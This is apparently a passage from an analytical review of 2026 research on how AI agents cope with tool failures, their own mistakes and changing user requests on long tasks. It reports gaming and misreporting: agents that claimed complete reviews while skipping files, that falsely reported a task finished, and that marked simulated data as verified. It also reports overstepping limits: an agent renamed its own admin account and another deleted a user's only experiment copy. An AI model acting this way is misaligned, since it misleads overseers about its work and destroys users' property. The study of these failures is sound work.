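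To measure whether agents noticed faults, a judge model read the tool call, the result and the agent's next words, without being told whether there had been a fault. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of loud failures and 58.8% of silent ones. Detection rates for the three loud faults were within a percentage point of each other, although each fault calls for a different response. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so they would have flagged some of the corrupted values even if those values had been correct. If false alarms are equally common when the value is wrong, the corruption itself prompted a reaction in about 44% of the trials without a false alarm.

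The judge could only assess what agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a failure but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. The judge and a human agreed on whether the agent had noticed in 86% of the trials both had coded. When Kraishan told two of the models to check every result against what they expected, detection barely changed.

Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the environment at the end of a faulted trial with the same model's result on a clean run of the same task. Models vary from run to run, and two clean runs agreed only 63.3% of the time. Agreement was close to that baseline after a timeout (59.6%), a renamed parameter (59.2%) or a corrupted value (60.4%). Only a missing tool clearly lowered agreement, to 39.9%.

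Kraishan's explanation is that losing a tool is the one fault that no retry can undo. But the paper also states that calls after the fault behave normally, so it is unclear whether the missing tool came back. If it did, some agents failed because they never tried it again.

Agents that noticed a fault recovered about as often as those that did not (55.6% against 55.7%). This comparison combines different types of fault, and corruption is the hardest type to notice but among the easiest to recover from. Within a single type of fault, agents that noticed it recovered somewhat more often, but the link weakened once Kraishan also controlled for differences between models. The models that reasoned at length noticed fewer faults than the models they were paired with and changed their next action more often, but there was no difference in recovery.

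### Wrong answers in an intact environment

The two studies seem to disagree about silent failures. In the sandbox, silent failures produced the most false answers, but in Kraishan's trials the end state was about the same as with no fault.

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in grading. Kaynar and colleagues grade the answer the agent asserts, so a wrong number fails the run. Kraishan grades the final state of the environment, so a run in which the agent reads a wrong fuel level and reports it to the user counts as recovered, because the car's state is unchanged. If the treasurer's agent works from an incomplete list of March payments, her summary is wrong, but a test that checks only the bank's records would pass the run because those records are unchanged.

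An agent may reach the correct end state by guessing. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* examines airline tasks in which a lookup the agent needs has failed. Agents sometimes changed records without information to justify the change and still completed the task.

The faults also differ in how long they last. Kraishan's corruption happens only once, so a second look at the data returns the true value. In the sandbox, the same call returns damaged data every time. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that two fault-injection runs can have the same fault and the same result even though a later tool call revealed the truth in only one of them. The uncertainty range for Kraishan's clean rate is 53% to 73%, which could hide a loss of several points.

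### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

ToolMaze, a benchmark by Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tests both distinctions together. Its 400 tasks require chains of simulated tools, and the researchers worked out every valid route through each task before injecting a fault. Averaged over nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents that had been warned about possible tool failures recovered from this share of the faults they met:

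| | Clears on retry | Persists |
|---|---|---|
| Loud failure | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent failure | 27.7% | 17.6% |

ToolMaze also reports success rates without injected faults, which the sandbox study lacks. Without a warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked, 49% after a brief loud error and 6% after a brief silent one. A warning in the prompt raised the last two figures to 75.5% and 28%. ToolMaze counts a run as successful only if the agent responds to the fault correctly, by retrying or switching to another route, so the 6% is more a measure of whether the agent reacted than of how much harm the bad value did. When a fault persists and the task has no other route, the correct response is to stop and report the fault.

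Persistent faults were also harder to recover from in another test. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a small model recovered from 47.7% of timeouts that happened once but only 14.6% of those that recurred when it retried. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar contrast between broken tools and bad data, with agents passing an average of 9.2 out of 10 tests when a tool failed to run properly and 4.8 when the data was bad.

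*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) looks like an exception because its agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with injected timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses and 93.75% with rate limits, where a service refuses further requests for a while. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the gaps between them amount to at most four successes and mean little. Many runs probably met no fault at all, since the tasks take about two to five calls and only about one call in six failed. The test also graded the end state, which would explain why partial responses appeared nearly harmless, as corrupted values did in Kraishan's trials.

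Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, wrote software that alerts agents to silent failures. It learns rules for a tool's results from normal runs, such as that prices should be above zero. When a result breaks a rule, the software notifies the agent and lists other tools it could use. On 80 hard ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, this raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Without the list of tools, the notice made no measurable difference, which fits Kraishan's finding that noticing a fault is not enough.

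### Which tool failures success depends on absorbing

Success on long tasks depends on absorbing **brief errors**, because a long run contains many calls and an agent that gave up at the first timeout would fail whenever it needed that call. But a simple mechanism can absorb most of them. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) simulated 100 tasks with injected faults, and a harness that simply retried failed calls completed 94.5% of them. Such a harness doesn't want anything in Soares's sense, since it meets one kind of obstacle with one fixed response. An agent's success with timeouts is therefore weak evidence for his claim about long tasks.

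A missing tool is much closer to what he had in mind, because the agent has to reach the same outcome another way. Success depends on absorbing this kind of failure whenever another way exists, and current agents are poor at it. When no other way exists, the agent can only report what it could not do. If it pushed on, it would end up in a loop or make up an answer.

Wrong data that a tool returns without an error matter when the outcome depends on them. If the user asked for the revenue total, an unnoticed gap in the rows ruins the run, so success depends on absorbing the fault. The gap may do no harm if the agent only glanced at the value while booking a flight. Persistence does not help with this kind of failure, because nothing looks like an obstacle. The agent that reported 32,000 needed to doubt a result that seemed fine. The harness can do part of this checking, for example by comparing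 the number of rows received with the number in the source.

### From a handful of calls to hours of work

All of these tasks are short, so any conclusion from them about runs of several hours is an inference. The sandbox tasks need a minimum of 2 to 7 tool calls, Kraishan's reference solutions typically use 7, and the longest ToolMaze route has 15. Kraishan also stopped every trial after 15 calls, and 27% of trials reached that limit. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) criticizes ReliabilityBench for covering only short tasks and two models.

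An invented example shows how uncertain that inference is. Suppose an agent makes 800 tool calls in a run and one call in 200 silently returns incomplete data, giving four faults. If each fault led to a false result as often as in the sandbox (38.3%), only 14% of runs would avoid a false result. But nearly every tool call feeds into the answer in a task of seven calls, while many do not in a task of 800. If only one fault in ten mattered, and those faults led to false results at the sandbox rate, 86% of runs would avoid one.

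The length of a task also affects what happens after a fault. A later call may expose the error while there is still time to correct it, or the agent may save the wrong value in notes that it relies on for the rest of the run. None of these experiments followed an injected fault for long enough to show which is more common.

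## The agent's own mistakes in failed runs

When an agent saves a wrong value in its notes, the value later looks the same as a correct one. By then it hardly matters whether the error came from a tool or the agent. The next step uses the value, later steps use the results, and the record fills with text consistent with the error.

The treasurer's agent, for example, merged two donors who share a surname. As a result, it adds their gifts together, puts the combined donor on the list of large givers, and writes one thank-you letter instead of two. Comparing its total for the year with the bank's would not reveal the mistake, because merging donors doesn't change the total. Only a check of the donors themselves would reveal it, and the agent has treated that job as finished since the first hour.

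Summaries can make this worse, because "not checked" can turn into "verified" when the harness shortens the record. Agents also write false assurances themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 68% of runs had coding agents skipping files they had been told to review. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files.

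### Eighty-one turns of waiting

Wang and colleagues take their main example from the published record of an agent in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, on the company's chat system where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server.

The agent was logged in to the chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Alex. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes and 98 actions. The agent had copied nothing, and its account still had the wrong name.

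The agent messaged the wrong person, an ordinary slip that it could have fixed by checking the recipient's name. The slip ruined the run because the agent recorded that it had asked Alex and then waited for a reply, which would have been reasonable if the record had been true. The screen twice showed evidence that the record was wrong, but the agent did not react. The harness also had no rule to stop the waiting, such as one requiring the agent to check who received a message after ten turns without an answer.

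The agent persisted throughout and never dropped or changed its target. But as with the incomplete sales records, it met nothing that looked like an obstacle.

### Evidence that nobody used

To find out how errors like this develop, Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of failures on questions that require web searches and reading files. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields, including the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, any evidence against the error, and what the agents did about it.

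The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure typically became visible after another 67% of the run. In 42% of runs, the original fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, for example by giving a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record already contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 of these, at least one agent had read the evidence but none mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. Together these make up 88% of the 68 runs. In one case, a checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

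Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. A new plan typically changed the next action but not the false belief behind it, so the agents fell into the same loop in a different form.

These figures don't measure how often agents recover from mistakes, because the researchers studied only failed runs. An agent that notices contrary evidence and repairs its mistake will often succeed, which excludes its run from the sample. Suppose agents make an early mistake in 1,000 runs, contrary evidence appears in all of them, and agents use it to save 900. All 100 failed runs would contain unused evidence, even though agents had recovered from 90% of the mistakes.

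No human checked the annotations for this study. In the Who&When runs, where people had already marked the decisive mistake, Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of cases. The collections date from 2025, so the systems are old by the standards of late 2026.

Some runs ended because of an environment failure, not an agent's mistake. Magentic-One, one of the six systems, accounts for 58 runs in the full Who&When collection. In 26 of these, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and crashed the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of the 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's annotators attributed 21 of those 25 failures to agents other than the coordinator, usually the one that browsed the web. Some of these runs might have failed anyway because of an agent's earlier mistake.

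### After the first mistake

A collection that includes successful runs can show more about recovery. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs of software repair, command-line work and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two independent annotators agreed well on that step (kappa 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

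After a first mistake, agents failed the task in 69.5% of runs. In 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught it in only about one run in seven.

The results differ greatly between kinds of work:

- In software repair, agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks. A failing test or an error message often exposed what their own reasoning had missed.
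- In command-line work, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks, because the environment gave them less help in finding and confirming a repair.

An equal mix of the two would give a recovery rate of about 46%, compared with 30.5% in the actual mix, which contains far more command-line runs. So the 69.5% is not a general property of agents. Rahman and colleagues call the recovery finding directional, and their preprint still has placeholders for further analysis of recovery.

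The definition of a mistake also affects the result. Annotators were looking for steps that led away from a solution, so we can infer little from the 69.5% about small slips, such as a misspelt file name that the agent corrects a moment later. Some of the marked mistakes may still have been harmless, and Rahman and colleagues count an agent as recovered if it solves the task, whether or not it repaired anything.

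About 43% of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake and failed gradually. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Across more than 3,100 runs, two other problems, poor planning and forgotten information, came to dominate the failures as tasks grew longer. The build-up of earlier errors was one of seven failure categories, and a run could belong to several. A language model sorted the failures, and the researchers checked its labels against human labels on 40 runs.

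### Agents that inherit their own errors

Another way to study recovery is to put an agent back into a run that has already gone wrong. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, chained everyday desktop tasks together, typically three at a time, so that the result of one became an input to another. They recorded the correct value at every step so they could trace a failure to the mistake that caused it.

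Six agents attempted the chained tasks. The researchers took 619 failed runs, repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, and rebuilt the computer's state at up to six points in each run, from 0 to 25 steps after the decisive mistake. From each point, the agent that had made the mistake continued for up to 100 more steps. It received the earlier steps as its own history, with no warning.

In one of the original runs, a user asked for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a restaurant chain. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, failed to open his order history at step 3 and kept building on that failure. The error became apparent only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. The median delay between a mistake and the first clear sign of it was 17 steps. In 60% of the failures where a sign appeared at all, it appeared at the last step.

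The table gives each agent's lowest and highest result across the six takeover points. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three runs.

| Agent | Solved from a clean start | Inherited errors recognised | Solved after takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% |
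| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% |

An agent's success rate from a clean start is a poor guide to whether it recognises its own errors. OpenCUA-72B is a much weaker agent than Kimi-K3 but recognised more of its own errors at most takeover points. The inherited error explains only part of the fall in success between clean starts and takeovers, because the clean-start figures come from the original tasks, while the takeover tasks are longer, chained tasks that the agent had already failed. Kimi-K3 would probably score well below 66.9% on fresh attempts at those chained tasks.

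Recognising an error helped only a little. Agents completed 15.6% of runs in which they recognised the error and 12.2% of those in which they did not. They often identified the problem but left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences. Kraishan similarly found that noticing injected tool faults did little for recovery.

Hu and colleagues also trained a small model on 8,577 examples of agents repairing mistakes. The share of inherited errors it recognised rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, and its success rate on clean-start tasks, which contain no planted errors, rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training the same model on a matched amount of text from successful runs raised recognition to only 23.6% and clean-start success to 13.8%. This is good evidence that a better ability to recover improves ordinary performance, but the model started from a very low base, and stronger agents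 might gain less.

### Whether one error makes the next more likely

In software repair, Rahman and colleagues found that a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In command-line work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. These differences don't by themselves show that errors cause more errors, because a mixture of easy and hard runs can produce the same pattern. Zhao identified this problem in the curves fitted to METR's data.

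Suppose agents get 2% of steps wrong in 19 out of 20 runs and 60% wrong in the remaining run, and no error affects any other. The error rate would then be 3.2% after a correct step and 37.5% after a wrong one, very close to the software figures.

Experiments that change the history avoid this problem. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, so the models only had to carry out the plan. Putting wrong earlier outputs into the record lowered later accuracy. Wang and colleagues regard this as the closest thing to a direct test. They also cite *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which compared repeated runs by the same model on the same task. After a tool call off the usual route, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the route too. An unusual call need not be an error, but this comparison holds the difficulty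 of the task fixed.

Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business, offers weaker evidence of the same effect. Some runs collapsed after the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. The difficulty of the decisions cannot explain these collapses, since Backlund and Petersson kept the decisions simple and capable models made a profit in most runs. An early mistake that affected later decisions might explain them, but nobody corrected the mistakes to see whether the business would recover.

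*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) reports contrary evidence. It gave models partly finished tasks whose records already contained errors, such as missing tool calls or steps in the wrong order. The models completed 89% to 95% of these tasks on the first attempt. Success fell by no more than 1.5 points in the harder version, where several errors had spread across earlier rounds. The same models often revised the plan poorly, scoring 23 to 58 out of 100.

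Models can apparently finish these tasks without understanding what went wrong if they can keep trying. The tasks use simulated tools, and the models see the results of their calls immediately. A desktop agent doesn't get such immediate feedback about an error in a file it finished editing 20 steps ago.

### The arithmetic of recovery

If every step must be right and steps succeed independently, the chance of a perfect run is p^N, where N is the number of steps and p is the chance of getting each one right. At p = 0.99, that chance falls below one half at 69 steps. The calculation leaves out recovery from errors and assumes that an error never affects later steps.

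Wang and colleagues use a model with three states to show what recovery changes. A run is clean, contaminated (it contains an error that someone could still repair) or failed. At each step, three things can happen:

- A clean run becomes contaminated with probability q.
- A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, because the agent or something else repairs the error.
- A contaminated run fails with probability b, and a failed run stays failed.

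If C is the probability that the run is clean and X the probability that it is contaminated, the next step gives

C′ = (1 − q)C + rX

X′ = qC + (1 − r − b)X

Wang and colleagues chose q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 for illustration, not from data. Without recovery (r = 0), the chance that a run is still clean after 100 steps is 0.97^100, or about 5%. The table shows what happens as r rises.

| Chance of repair per step (r) | Errors repaired before they become fatal | Clean after 100 steps | Contaminated | Failed |
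|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 23% | 8% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 58% | 6% | 36% |

The second column is r/(r + b), because a contaminated run must end in either repair or failure. It corresponds to h, the share of disturbances handled, in the formula for success over time. At r = 0.25, about 3 errors arise per 100 steps, and one in six is fatal. At that rate of 0.5 fatal errors per 100 steps, e^(−0.5), or 61%, of runs would not have failed after 100 steps. The model gives a slightly higher share, 64%, because an error takes some time to become fatal.

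In this model, halving the number of errors helps about as much as repairing half of them. An agent that makes half as many errors but repairs none has a clean run after 100 steps 22% of the time, compared with 23% for an agent that makes the usual number and repairs half. In practice, r is not constant. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the three strongest agents all did best when they took control 20 steps after the mistake, rather than immediately after it. At 25 steps, when the screenshot of the mistake had dropped out of their history, all three solved fewer tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that an error becomes easier to notice as its effects spread, but harder to trace and repair once the original evidence is gone.

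### How much success depends on recovery

Success depends on handling a kind of disturbance when λcT, the expected number of disturbances that would be fatal if unhandled, is large. Rahman and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate. Software runs average 28 steps, and 3% of steps that follow a correct one are wrong, so a run has about 0.8 new mistakes. Command-line runs average 33 steps and about 1.7 new mistakes.

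At the software rate, a run ten times as long would contain about 8 new mistakes. If half of the unrepaired mistakes were fatal, an agent that repaired none would finish about 1.5% of such runs. The estimate is crude because the runs behind it come from collections that mix models and may not represent any single agent. Still, the other four kinds of disturbance are rare or absent in METR's tasks, so success there depends most on handling the agent's own mistakes.

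The agent doesn't have to do all of this itself. Software tests catch many mistakes that agents overlook, and a harness can go further by checking the work in stages. Without checks, an agent with a 90% chance of getting through each hour of a 24-hour task would complete it 8% of the time. If the harness checked each hour's work and let the agent redo a bad hour once, the rate would rise to 79%, or to 51% if the check missed one bad hour in five.

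Voting on individual steps can help. If three independent attempts at each step are each right 99% of the time and the harness takes the majority answer, the chance of success falls below one half at about 2,300 steps instead of 69. Wang and colleagues note that a system that splits work into tiny steps and votes on the answers has completed a million-step task. But this requires a task that can be split that finely and attempts that make different errors, and copies of one model tend to make the same ones.

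Choosing among complete runs also helps somewhat. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to judge runs and had it pick the best of several attempts at each task. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of command-line tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench.

However, restarting is not always enough. Wang and colleagues estimate that going back to just before the original fault would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs, because in most of the others the agents would have resumed with the same bad plan or instructions. Some mistakes also can't be undone. One agent in Rahman and colleagues' collection ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The grader scored the run as solved. The agent had absorbed the full disk and reached the requested outcome, but the user would probably not have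 accepted losing the experiment, which no restart could recover.

Soares's argument fits the agent's own mistakes better than it fits a timeout, because an agent that goes wrong has to get back to the original outcome from a state that nobody planned for. But the agents in the failed runs showed plenty of persistence, and lacked a readiness to doubt their earlier work and check it against the environment. Tests, voting and a separate judge can supply part of that without pursuing any outcome of their own.

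## Requests that users change during the run

When a user changes the request, work that was correct when the agent did it can become wrong, and the agent fails by definition if it carries on to the original outcome. The treasurer's agent might have correct totals for January to December when she asks for the financial year instead. The matched payments and the donor list are still good, but the yearly totals and any letters that quote them are now wrong. The agent has to drop part of its target, keep the rest, and find the finished work that depended on the part it dropped.

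### How InterruptBench builds a change of mind

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind* with a benchmark called InterruptBench. It uses 165 web tasks that people had already verified, on five kinds of site: a forum, a code-hosting service, an online shop, a shop's administration pages and a map. The agent clicks, types and moves between pages, and can call the language model up to 30 times per task.

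The researchers worked backwards from the verified task, which is what the user ends up wanting. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a different opening request for each task, along with a follow-up message that turns the opening request into the verified one. This way the original answer key still applies. There are three types of change:

- Addition: the opening request lacks a detail, and the message supplies it.
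- Revision: the opening request contains a wrong detail, and the message corrects it.
- Retraction: the opening request contains an extra condition, and the message withdraws it.

Each message had to be necessary, meaning that an agent that ignored it would reach a different answer. The researchers reviewed all the messages by hand.

To time the message, the researchers first let the agent finish the opening request and counted its actions. They then replayed the run up to 60% of that count, delivered the message, and let the agent continue from there with the website and its history as they were. A run succeeds if its result matches the final request, which a program checks from the answer's text, the page's address or the state of the site. The researchers also graded the uninterrupted runs, in which the agent never received the message, against the final request. This shows what happens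 when an agent carries on as if nothing had changed.

### One example of each type

Zou and colleagues describe an addition on the map site. A user asks how the walking time to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh compares with the driving time. After the agent enters a start in downtown Pittsburgh on the directions page and clicks "Go", the user adds that the trip starts at Randyland, elsewhere in the city. The destination and the comparison stay the same, but the agent has to replace the start and compute both times again. In a failed run, the agent left the old start in the form and compared times for the wrong trip. In a successful run, it changed the start and requested new routes before answering.

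The examples of the other two types are invented. In a revision of the same task, the user writes that they meant the University of Pittsburgh, not Carnegie Mellon. The start is now right but the destination is wrong, so both times are useless.

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest red kettle with at least 100 reviews, then retracts the review requirement after the agent has found one. The agent has to go back to the kettles it rejected for having too few reviews, because one of them may be cheaper. It could easily leave its answer unchanged, since the kettle it found is still red and still has enough reviews.

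### Results by type of change

Zou and colleagues tested three of Anthropic's Claude models and three open-weight models. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed after receiving the message, with the share completed without it in brackets.

| Agent | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
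| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Each agent did about equally well on all three types once it had the message. The figures in brackets differ much more and give a rough estimate of c, the chance that an unhandled disturbance ruins a run. Opus 4.5 would lose about 96% of its successes by ignoring revisions, 76% by ignoring additions, and 41% by ignoring retractions. Neither this benchmark nor the experiments with injected tool faults can be used to estimate λ.

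The retraction results are the least trustworthy. Opus 4.5 passed 50 of the 165 retraction tasks without learning that the user had withdrawn a condition, although every message was supposed to change the answer. In those tasks, that condition may have made no difference to the answer, or the agent may have ignored it from the start.

Zou and colleagues conclude that changes of this kind remain hard for strong models. They report no runs in which the agent had the final request from the beginning, so it is unclear from their figures how much of the difficulty comes from the change. If Opus 4.5 would complete 55% of these tasks with the final request from the start, the changes made almost no difference, but if it would complete 80%, they eliminated nearly a third of its successes.

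*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how long an agent takes to recover after a customer's goal shifts mid-conversation. In InterruptBench, agents that recovered did so quickly. When the user added to the request, Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of tasks within ten actions of the message, and 20 more actions added only 5 percentage points.

A harder version spreads three necessary changes over a run. Opus 4.5 completed 21% of tasks after one message, 36% after two and 42% after all three. The rate rises because the agent lacks part of the request until the third message arrives, not because interruptions themselves help. The 42% is therefore the figure comparable to the 52% to 55% for single changes, and it suggests that several changes are harder to handle than one. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed one task fewer after three messages than after two, although the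 third should have helped.

### Early and late changes

The researchers also delivered the message at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the opening run's length. Opus 4.5 completed 47%, 56%, 55% and 57% of tasks, respectively, and Sonnet 4.5 completed 47%, 44%, 41% and 42%. Zou and colleagues infer that large models do better with late changes because they reuse their progress, while smaller models do worse because outdated assumptions mislead them.

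The evidence for this is weak. With 165 tasks, each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so Sonnet's decline could be chance. The published table seems to contain copying errors for the smaller models. Haiku's results at the last three points are identical to DeepSeek's on every site, and Mistral's at the last point are identical to Qwen's. The remaining evidence is from Opus 4.5, which did worse only with the earliest changes.

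The "late" messages also arrived after few actions. Opus 4.5's opening runs averaged 11 to 20 actions, depending on the type of change, so a message at 80% arrived around the 9th to 16th action. By then the agent has filled in some forms and read some pages, and has little finished work to undo.

### Software with requirements that change

Coding projects test this better, because later rounds build on code the agent wrote earlier. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 26 projects, each with 5 to 15 rounds of requests. The agent keeps the same files and conversation throughout a project. After each round, automatic tests check everything the user still wants, and one failed round ends the attempt. When a request overturns an earlier one, tests for the new behavior replace the tests for the old.

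In one 15-round project, the user asks for a program that processes data tables and records checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. In round 5, the user asks for a different kind of checksum, stored in a different place. In round 10, the user replaces the field that holds it with two fields under new names, so the agent must stop writing the old field without breaking anything else that reads those records. In round 15, the user changes another type of code, and the tests still cover the surviving requirements of the 14 earlier rounds.

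Claude Opus 4.7 reached the end of 42% of the projects in at least one of four attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so for 38%. In early rounds, agents passed 43% of rounds that extended the program, 32% of those that corrected earlier behavior, and 25% of those that overturned a core assumption. These differences narrowed in later rounds. Agents failed mostly because they missed a requirement, but for mid-strength agents a frequent secondary cause was that the program still followed requests the user had withdrawn.

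Shen and colleagues also tested each round separately, starting from a correct reference solution to the earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 79% of rounds this way but earned 44% of the credit when it built on its own work. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap in cases like this to problems that accumulate in the agent's own files. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, though. An agent that passes each round 79% of the time and stops at its first failure earns about 40% of the credit over eight rounds, even if its earlier work does no harm. Taking the best of four attempts should raise that figure considerably, unless the attempts tend to fail at the same rounds.

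Agents also have difficulty keeping earlier requirements working, even when later requests don't withdraw any. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 coding tasks in which later requests only add or clarify requirements. Across 12 models, 11.4% of the requirements that had worked at one check failed at a later one. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 72.1% of tasks when it also received reports of its failures.

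In FeatureLoop, which makes a comparison that InterruptBench lacks, models completed 40.3% of tasks when they got all the requirements at the start and 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, with no failure reports in either case. *SpecPath* (2026) cites several studies in which coding performance depended on how a fixed goal was presented. A score on tasks with changing requests therefore mixes the effect of the change with the effect of receiving the work in pieces.

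### The cost of undoing finished work

Suppose a job takes L hours, the request changes after a fraction f of it, and a share s of the finished work no longer fits. Replacing that work takes about s·f·L extra hours, plus the time to find and remove it. For example, if the request changes 60% of the way through an eight-hour job and a quarter of the finished work no longer fits, the agent loses 1.2 of its 4.8 hours of work. It then has 4.4 hours of work left, compared with 8 if it starts again.

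Starting again removes all the outdated work but exposes the agent to 3.6 more hours of other disturbances. In an earlier example, an agent that handles 95% of disturbances meets a fatal one every 20 hours on average. At that rate, about 16% of runs would fail during the extra hours. Repair is therefore better unless the agent leaves behind outdated work that spoils the result in more than about one run in six. Repair's advantage shrinks as the share of wasted work grows.

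Neither approach helps with actions that the agent can't take back. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) describes a simulated shop where a customer first wanted to exchange items for a larger bottle and a dimmer desk lamp, then asked for a return. One agent had already submitted the exchange, which changed the order's status and blocked the return. In a separate conversation with another agent, the customer changed their mind before the exchange went through, and the return succeeded. The conversations developed differently, so the comparison does not show that the second agent was more careful.

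*AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that restores an agent's files to an earlier state, but the system cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. An agent can reduce the work a change causes by leaving irreversible steps until last. If the treasurer's agent finishes the summary and drafts all the letters before it sends any, a change in the fourth hour requires some redrafting, whereas sending each letter as soon as it is ready would mean writing to donors again to correct the first one.

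### When the world changes and the goal does not

Some events disrupt a plan without changing what the user wants. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Meta first presented in *ARE* (2025), tests agents in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a shop. The clock keeps running while the model thinks, and messages and other events arrive whether or not the agent has done anything.

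Froger and colleagues give an example in their conference slides. A user asks the agent to schedule a call with Kaitlyn tomorrow at 9 and one with Adelaide on Friday at 8, and to email them the details. The agent should update the calendar if either reschedules and ask for a new time if either cancels. Adelaide then cancels, and Kaitlyn moves her call to Friday at 9. The agent has to remove or change calendar entries that were correct when it made them, just as it would after a changed request. But the user still wants what they asked for, so the agent absorbs these events.

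The grader compares every action that changes something, such as making a booking or sending an email, with a list that human annotators prepared, and checks order and timing. Agents can read any amount without penalty.

Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored highest on the adaptability scenarios, at 42.1%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 40.4%, a difference within the margin of error. On scenarios that only require a long sequence of correct actions, the models scored 62.1% and 69.2%, respectively. The unexpected events may explain the lower adaptability scores, but the two sets contain different scenarios, so the adaptability set may be harder for other reasons.

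These were still the best scores on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* in June 2026. The leaderboard had no entries after September 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

An agent's speed can matter as much as its judgment. On scenarios with deadlines, GPT-5 at the same setting scored 0%, but it scored 34.4% when the researchers stopped the clock while the model was thinking. An agent can usually still act on a user's correction when it reads it, but an event in the world can remove an option before the agent responds.

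### Telling one from the other

An agent may need a new plan because the user has changed the goal or because conditions have changed. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is changing a program's interface, the commands that other programs use to call it, when the user asks it to keep the existing interface and alter only the code behind it. The old plan no longer applies, but what the agent has learned about the code is still useful. The paper notes that a failed tool or a new observation can also invalidate a plan. The new plan then has the same goal as the old one, whereas the user's message changes the goal.

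The sender is the most useful clue to whether a message changes the goal. The user can change it, but a friend's email or an error message usually changes only the facts. But a user who writes "Adelaide has cancelled" is reporting a fact, and the instruction about rescheduling lets Kaitlyn change the time of a call, though nothing else in the user's calendar. A changed goal can also arrive in a file. In four of the EvoCode-Bench projects, the user may say only that the specification has changed, and the agent has to open it to find out how.

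The wording of the request settles some of the remaining cases. If the user asked for a ticket on the 9 o'clock train and the price rises, the agent should still buy it. If the user set a limit of £50 and the ticket now costs £60, the agent should ask, because only the user can decide whether to raise the limit or give up the trip.

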